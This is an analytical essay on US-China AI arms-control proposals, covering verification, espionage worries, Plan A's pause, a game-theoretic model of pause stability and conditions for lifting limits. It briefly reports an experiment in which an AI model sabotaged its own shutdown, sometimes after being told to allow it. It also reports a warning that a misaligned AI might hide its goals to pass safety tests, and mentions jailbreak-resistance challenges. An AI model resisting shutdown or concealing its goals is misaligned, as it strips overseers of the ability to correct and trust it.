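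Data centres fit this theory closely, because the same building can serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. A rival could also use a chip register to choose targets. Scher's team see an advantage in gathering chips into a few declared sites, where inspectors could easily watch and disable them. This makes a secret breakout harder, but the country that owns the chips could see it as preparation for an attack.

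Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm, as the United States and China can. But an inspector checking a training run might learn how a company builds its most valuable product, whereas inspectors under a nuclear treaty could often look at a missile without learning much about the rest of the economy.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that in AI this problem reinforces itself. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions make its rival less certain that the government is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification. That requires more access, which makes the fear of espionage worse.

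AI speeds up this loop because the software that finds a hidden training run can also find secrets in harmless-looking records. A series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what they might reveal then as well as now. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

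Daley sees no way to break the loop but suggests two ways to slow it. One is "filterability": inspectors collect only what they need, and the inspected country can check what they took, kept and passed on. Researchers have tried methods for limiting disclosure on six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods would withstand a hostile state. The other is for experts trusted by both sides to test possible ways of cheating beforehand. That would make it harder for opponents to present every imaginable trick as proof that the agreement can't be verified, as opponents of the test ban did with underground cavities.

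The argument is plausible, but Daley bases it on nuclear history, and there is no AI agreement to test it on. Domestic politics can also help an agreement. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise helped make nuclear inspections possible in a similar way.

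### Declaring large runs without capping them

As a test case, Daley describes a weaker agreement in which the two countries declare large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them, but neither has to stop. It would forbid only secret runs. Operators would keep tamper-evident records, and the joint body would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match.

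The ceiling in the Scher draft works only if both governments believe that more capable AI is dangerous enough to justify giving it up, perhaps for decades. They must also roughly agree on where the danger begins, because they have to keep adjusting the limit. Daley's agreement doesn't require them to agree on either point. A government that fears losing control of AI would get early warning of its rival's most dangerous projects, and one that fears only its rival would be less likely to be taken by surprise.

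But Daley's agreement does require both governments to believe that a small lead in the race won't bring lasting dominance. Otherwise the leader will prefer secrecy. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" suggests that Washington might not accept even this. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what should follow. If a monitor reported a secret training run only after the developer had copied the finished model, the other side would learn of the cheating too late to do much about it.

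A missed violation would do less harm under Daley's agreement, because both countries would still be training large models and one secret run would give a smaller advantage. They could therefore accept less certain verification. But inspectors would monitor the world's most valuable training runs, whereas under the ceiling they would see only small runs using approved methods. The stricter agreement would protect secrets better in this respect, though it would expose more sites.

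The two designs overlap, since the second stage of the Scher plan also includes notice of large runs. Governments could start with declarations and later use the same chip register for a ceiling, though the partial test ban suggests that they might stop at declarations. Declarations would not directly prevent a loss of control, so a government that expected one soon would have to decide whether the warning alone was worth having.

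### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg reject both approaches. They argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law forces American companies to obey. Supporters of verification reply that an agreement need not depend on Chinese good faith. The Scher draft would give the United States its own inspectors and all the information the technical body gathered, and Scher and Thiergart want verification strong enough for a policy of "distrust and verify". Dodge and Hochberg's objection is stronger in the near term, because the chip-based methods aren't ready and a treaty signed today would rely heavily on human sources.

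Their second argument is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. Scher's team largely accept this. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They consider losing such a lead a small sacrifice for avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is close to zero would rather keep the lead, and no inspection system can settle that disagreement.

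Dodge and Hochberg also say that AI is impossible to inspect, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no visible change for an inspector to find. By their own account, the AI model Claude wrote much of the section that makes this argument. This is a strong objection to a ban on harmful uses, and it resembles the problem of fermenters under the Biological Weapons Convention. It is weaker against a limit on training, because inspectors would count chips and check how long they had been running. Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on chips, including those "already in the wild". A government that could find those chips to enforce export controls could also find them to enforce a treaty, and the controls they propose would fail if it couldn't.

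As historical evidence, they cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet cheating, and the "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which spread nuclear knowledge that some countries later used for weapons. They add that arms control lets an unscrupulous party learn more than an honest one. Cheating was certainly common, and the Soviet germ programme is a worse example than any they give. But that programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, whereas American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy its missiles under the INF Treaty. The warning from Atoms for Peace applies best to plans for sharing AI technology. It partly applies to the Scher draft, which would make chip sales easier and so leave China better equipped if the agreement collapsed.

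Dodge and Hochberg would have the United States move as fast as possible and deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing without asking its consent. This has the practical advantage of requiring no shared beliefs. They cite estimates that American and allied control over these technologies will last five to ten years, though only the longer estimates assume good enforcement. They also say enforcement has been poor, with restricted chips allegedly passing through Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking access to others through cloud services. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to close the cloud route by making overseas data centres identify their Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published that December, says the United States had not yet decided whether to enforce the controls or trade them away.

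Denying AI technology to other countries would not make American AI safer. Dodge and Hochberg report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. Scher's team would reply that a more capable system with the same tendency would be dangerous no matter who built it. The team's draft agreement also uses export controls, though mainly against states outside the agreement.

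## A temporary pause and the conditions for ending it

Scher's team would stop AI development below the level that leading laboratories had already reached, perhaps for decades. Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would let AI advance until it matched the best human experts and then hold it there for about five years. A government that doubts the danger might find Plan A easier to accept, because it would give up less and for a shorter time. But the two governments would have to maintain the pause while cheating became easier, and then agree that it was safe to end it.

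### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario, which it offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one.

The United States and China reach the deal in 2029 and stop developing new models, but keep running existing ones, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Most other countries join by 2030. Over the next five years, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and use AIs at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe. They relax the limit in 2040.

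The two governments have somewhat different reasons for signing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a small part of the plan. The American president fears an uncontrolled surge in AI but can't slow down alone, because China would gain a dangerous advantage. China shares some of these fears, and a tie would also suit it because it is losing the race.

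To check the deal, the two governments would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres open to each other's auditors. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and companies would have to publish their research. The plan depends on monitoring equipment like that described in the previous section, which Alexander thinks would take one or two years to get ready. He reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

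The money involved is modest by the industry's standards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the plan, puts the initial equipment at under $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1%, according to an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). These estimates come from the plan's supporters, and nobody has tried such a system on a government determined to cheat.

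Kokotajlo's team also worry that if the deal collapsed, a renewed race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one, because the world would keep building data centres during the slowdown. They therefore want the data centres built since the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down, which they call "mutually assured compute destruction". They put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

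### How long a lead lasts

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that the growth in computing power also makes the pause harder to keep in force. Gan models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

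If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. Suppose, with simpler invented numbers, that the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes a tenth of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 2.5 points. The follower begins by gaining 12.5 points a month, which would close the gap in eight months. By the time the gap is 50 points, it gains only 7.5 a month. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the full catch-up time is

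ln(1 + diffusion rate × gap ÷ own research) ÷ diffusion rate.

This gives 16 months, twice the estimate based on the initial speed. In Gan's main example, the follower likewise takes 12 months to close a six-month lag.

A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without falling behind. Gan finds that doing so, while continuing safety research, would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length would cut it to 27%, but a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months would cut it to 7%.

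That last figure assumes that the first country to reach expert-level AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country's programme continues, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what happens after the pause, which the agreement in the model does not control.

### Why growing compute weakens the agreement

During the pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that research speed doubles each time computing power quadruples. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has just as far to go but can do research faster, so its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

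The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. To see how much monitoring the leader needs, Gan uses a game in which both countries face the same set of payoffs. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1 to each. A country that advances while its rival waits gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race.

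If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only 1, the value of a race. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets more from racing than the 0.6 it would get by waiting. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what a country gets by keeping to the pause.

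Inspectors in the model find a violation at a random time, at a rate that depends on how much the two countries spend. With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of finding the violation requires a rate of about 0.032 findings a month. A shorter window requires a higher rate, which costs more because Gan assumes that each country pays 27 times the rate.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
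|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. That budget is enough to deter cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring required.

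Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8. By then, so little of the example's 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could overtake it. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

The countries can also make the agreement last longer by committing to equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check this. Gan calculates that matched research would cut the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. If the risk assumed in the payoffs is cut by the same proportion, the pause becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

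A 32% chance of catching a rival that cheats may not satisfy a government that cares more about its own security than about its rival's incentives, because a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, and each country would lose 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. Senators who wanted a nuclear test ban that nobody could evade would not have accepted Gan's standard.

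### When the two sides believe different risks

Month 18.9 in Gan's working paper is not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values behind them. The payoffs are based on an assumed 10% chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race.

The simulations of catastrophe use a much higher chance, 75% if the leader develops AI at full speed. This figure is also illustrative and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. ITmedia reports that the group's authors put the chance of AI causing human extinction, a narrower outcome than catastrophe, at 10 to 30%.

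When Gan uses the 75% scenario in the game, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that a leader who caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart development. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the leader's threat to restart is credible.

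At 25%, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth less. Both countries will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, about three days in. Halving the cost extends this to month 5.3.

Gan assumes that both countries believe the same figure. Suppose instead that the leader believes 75% and the follower 25%. The follower is then willing to pay for enough monitoring for only three days, or for 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much. The leader's threat to restart isn't credible until month 6.1, so the two conditions never hold at the same time. Each country could still have kept an agreement for a while with a rival that shared its beliefs.

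Smaller differences matter too. The next table goes back to the milder risks of 10, 20 and 40% and applies Gan's formulas with separate beliefs for each country.

| Beliefs about the risks | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Both believe Gan's figures | 18.9 months |
| The leader thinks each risk is a quarter lower | About 14 months |
| The follower thinks each risk is a quarter lower | About 3 months |
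| Either thinks each risk is half as high | It cannot start |

The follower's doubts do more damage than the leader's because the follower's shrinking catch-up time determines how much monitoring the agreement needs. Roussel and colleagues' model also made the follower's fear more important than the leader's, but for a different reason. A worried leader could offer to pay for the follower's inspections, but if the follower thinks the risks are half as high, the two countries' combined gain is 2.55, which is less than the monitoring cost of 3.12.

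### Whether Plan A's pause could last five years

Plan A would bring the two countries closer in AI capability before they paused, because it lets other companies and countries catch up. That spreads power more widely but removes much of the protection a lead provides. If the two are equal, either moves ahead as soon as it cheats, so Gan asks how big a lead would be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8, which is still short of the 60 months Plan A's pause is meant to last.

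Under Plan A, countries would limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping compute. If computing power also doubled once a year instead of twice, the 12.4 months in Gan's model would become about 22. Halving the cost of monitoring as well would extend this to about 48 months, and cutting it to a quarter would extend it to 72. The model therefore doesn't rule out a five-year pause, but the result depends heavily on a monitoring cost that nobody has measured. Kokotajlo's estimates suggest that the equipment would be cheap. However, Gan counts only such resource costs and leaves out the security risk of letting a rival look inside data centres, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

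The comparison is also imperfect because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's begins at the expert level, where Gan's model stops. Gan's results therefore apply more directly to the halt in 2029 than to the one in 2035. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches expert-level AI first after its scheduled restart, so cheating helps the follower only if it can do something important with a temporary lead.

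Destroying the newer data centres would slow the race after the agreement collapsed, but a government that cheated could use them until somebody noticed. Better algorithms create a similar problem. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter imagined an algorithm so efficient that either government could run superintelligence in secret. The agreement would then hold only if each government feared superintelligence enough to leave it alone, even knowing that the other might not. Early on, a government that feared only its rival could still comply, because inspectors would probably catch it cheating. As cheating became easier to hide, the agreement would depend more on both governments fearing the AI itself.

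### How other treaties end

Plan A's pause ends in 2040, but that date is flexible. Alexander says the restart comes then "just for narrative flow", and Kokotajlo would let the pause continue indefinitely if nobody had solved the safety problem. The governments would lift the limit when they were confident that superintelligence would be safe, and someone would have to decide when they had reached that point.

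Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end a pause. Finke examined how eight sets of agreements end, including START I, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None sets conditions for ending the whole agreement because it has achieved its purpose. Most of their ending clauses deal with states that want to leave early. An AI limit needs conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose, because many of its supporters hope that research will eventually make it unnecessary.

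Finke therefore looks for "relaxation conditions", which would let the parties raise a limit on training compute in steps. He judges them by four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the condition shows that the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it for profit.
- Verifiability: whether all parties can tell that somebody has met it.
- Sovereignty: whether a state can still get out if its assessment changes.
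- Precedent: whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect similar economic benefits from it. A government that joined mainly to restrain a rival would probably put verifiability or sovereignty first. The parties could therefore disagree about what makes a good condition before they discuss any particular one.

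Finke's ratings show that no option does well on everything.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term expires | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project begins | Medium | High | Low | Low |
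| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Withdrawal clauses protect a state from unforeseen threats, but they also cause disputes. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then changed its mind. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, which many other parties still don't recognise. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was legally simpler, but it still ended a limit whose purpose the two sides no longer agreed on.

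### Choosing what to wait for

The most accurate option is to end the pause once safety has progressed enough, which an expert council could judge. Finke suggests the council might estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government that weighed the dangers differently from the experts would be reluctant to let them decide.

Research milestones would leave the experts less discretion. Finke describes three kinds: mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, resistance to attempts to make it produce harmful output, and an explanation of its outputs in concepts people can understand. He doesn't recommend any of them as sufficient. In one test of resistance, participants spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model answer ten harmful questions, and nobody got all ten answered. When the developers opened a similar challenge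 to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Each milestone also addresses a different danger. Resistance to manipulation helps against terrorists, while understanding a model's reasoning helps against loss of control. Neither addresses unemployment or a rival's lead. Governments could sign the limit without saying which danger the pause is for, but they have to say so when they choose a milestone.

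The difficulty would be acute under Plan A. According to Alexander, China would sign partly because it is behind the United States. By 2035 it would have caught up and would no longer have that reason. It would still want to wait for the research if it was also seriously worried about losing control of AI. Otherwise it would see little reason to continue, and the United States would have given up its lead for a half-finished safety programme.

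The governments might still bargain over milestones without agreeing on the danger. In the earlier examples, A and B put the chance of disaster at 30% and 2%. Suppose both would lift the limit once their estimate fell below 1%, and both think laboratories are ten times as likely to reach a certain milestone if advanced AI is safe as if it isn't. Reaching that milestone would lower B's estimate to 0.2%, so B would be ready to restart. A's estimate would still be 4%, and a second, independent and equally informative milestone would be needed to lower it to 0.4%. B could agree at the outset to wait for both milestones in return for a concession on something else. The governments would then be bargaining over the number of milestones, as they might over the number of inspections in a test ban.

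This works only if the governments can name good milestones when they sign. If they choose badly, laboratories will have years to work towards a test that turns out to mean little. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI with bad goals might pass the test by hiding them until it no longer needed to.

Five years without a disaster would not settle the argument either, because B could say that the fears were exaggerated and A could say that the limit worked. Finke considers the absence of incidents only weak evidence that lifting a limit would be safe, and notes that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Plan A has an advantage here over a very low ceiling, because researchers could study expert-level AI during the pause.

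### What a fixed term can do

Finke proposes a compromise in which the limit would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

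Finke takes the idea of deciding later from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, because AI develops too fast for governments to study it first. The restrictions would apply immediately, and the parties would negotiate the conditions for lifting them.

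Five years of joint research could resolve a disagreement that comes from private information. Finke expects beliefs about AI risk to converge as the dangers become more obvious, and suggests surveying American and Chinese experts to find out where they already agree. If the disagreement comes from different priors, however, the parties may still disagree just as much after five years.

A fixed term still makes the limit easier to sign, because a sceptical government knows that a rival who is never satisfied can't trap it for decades. A known end date also reduces the incentive to cheat late in the pause, because the other side will restart soon anyway. An indefinite pause lacks that advantage, as does a fixed one that everybody expects the parties to extend.

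But a fixed term also lets every laboratory know when the limit could end. Finke expects developers who think it will lapse to prepare to expand as soon as it does. If computing power doubled every six months, they would have about a thousand times as much after five years. A fixed term could therefore lead to a faster race than the one it interrupted, unless the parties also limited the growth in chips.

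The default if the parties fail to agree matters more than the length of the term. Under Finke's proposal, the limit ends unless they accept the new conditions or an extension, so the government that fears AI least can wait for it to end. The more worried government would have to offer something for each extension, and probably more if its rival had caught up in the meantime. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. Any party could end the treaty after 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in 1934 after the other two refused it equality.

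The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a different default. After 25 years its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and they could not choose to end it. They had joined for different reasons, some to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and others to get civilian nuclear technology or a promise of disarmament. In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely, as part of a package that included new commitments on disarmament. They did not have to agree that the danger had passed or on which danger mattered most.

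An AI treaty could copy this by requiring the parties to choose between longer and shorter extensions until they agreed on conditions for relaxing the limit. The more worried government could then keep the limit in place by refusing every condition. A sceptical government would foresee this and would probably ask for a higher limit or refuse to sign.
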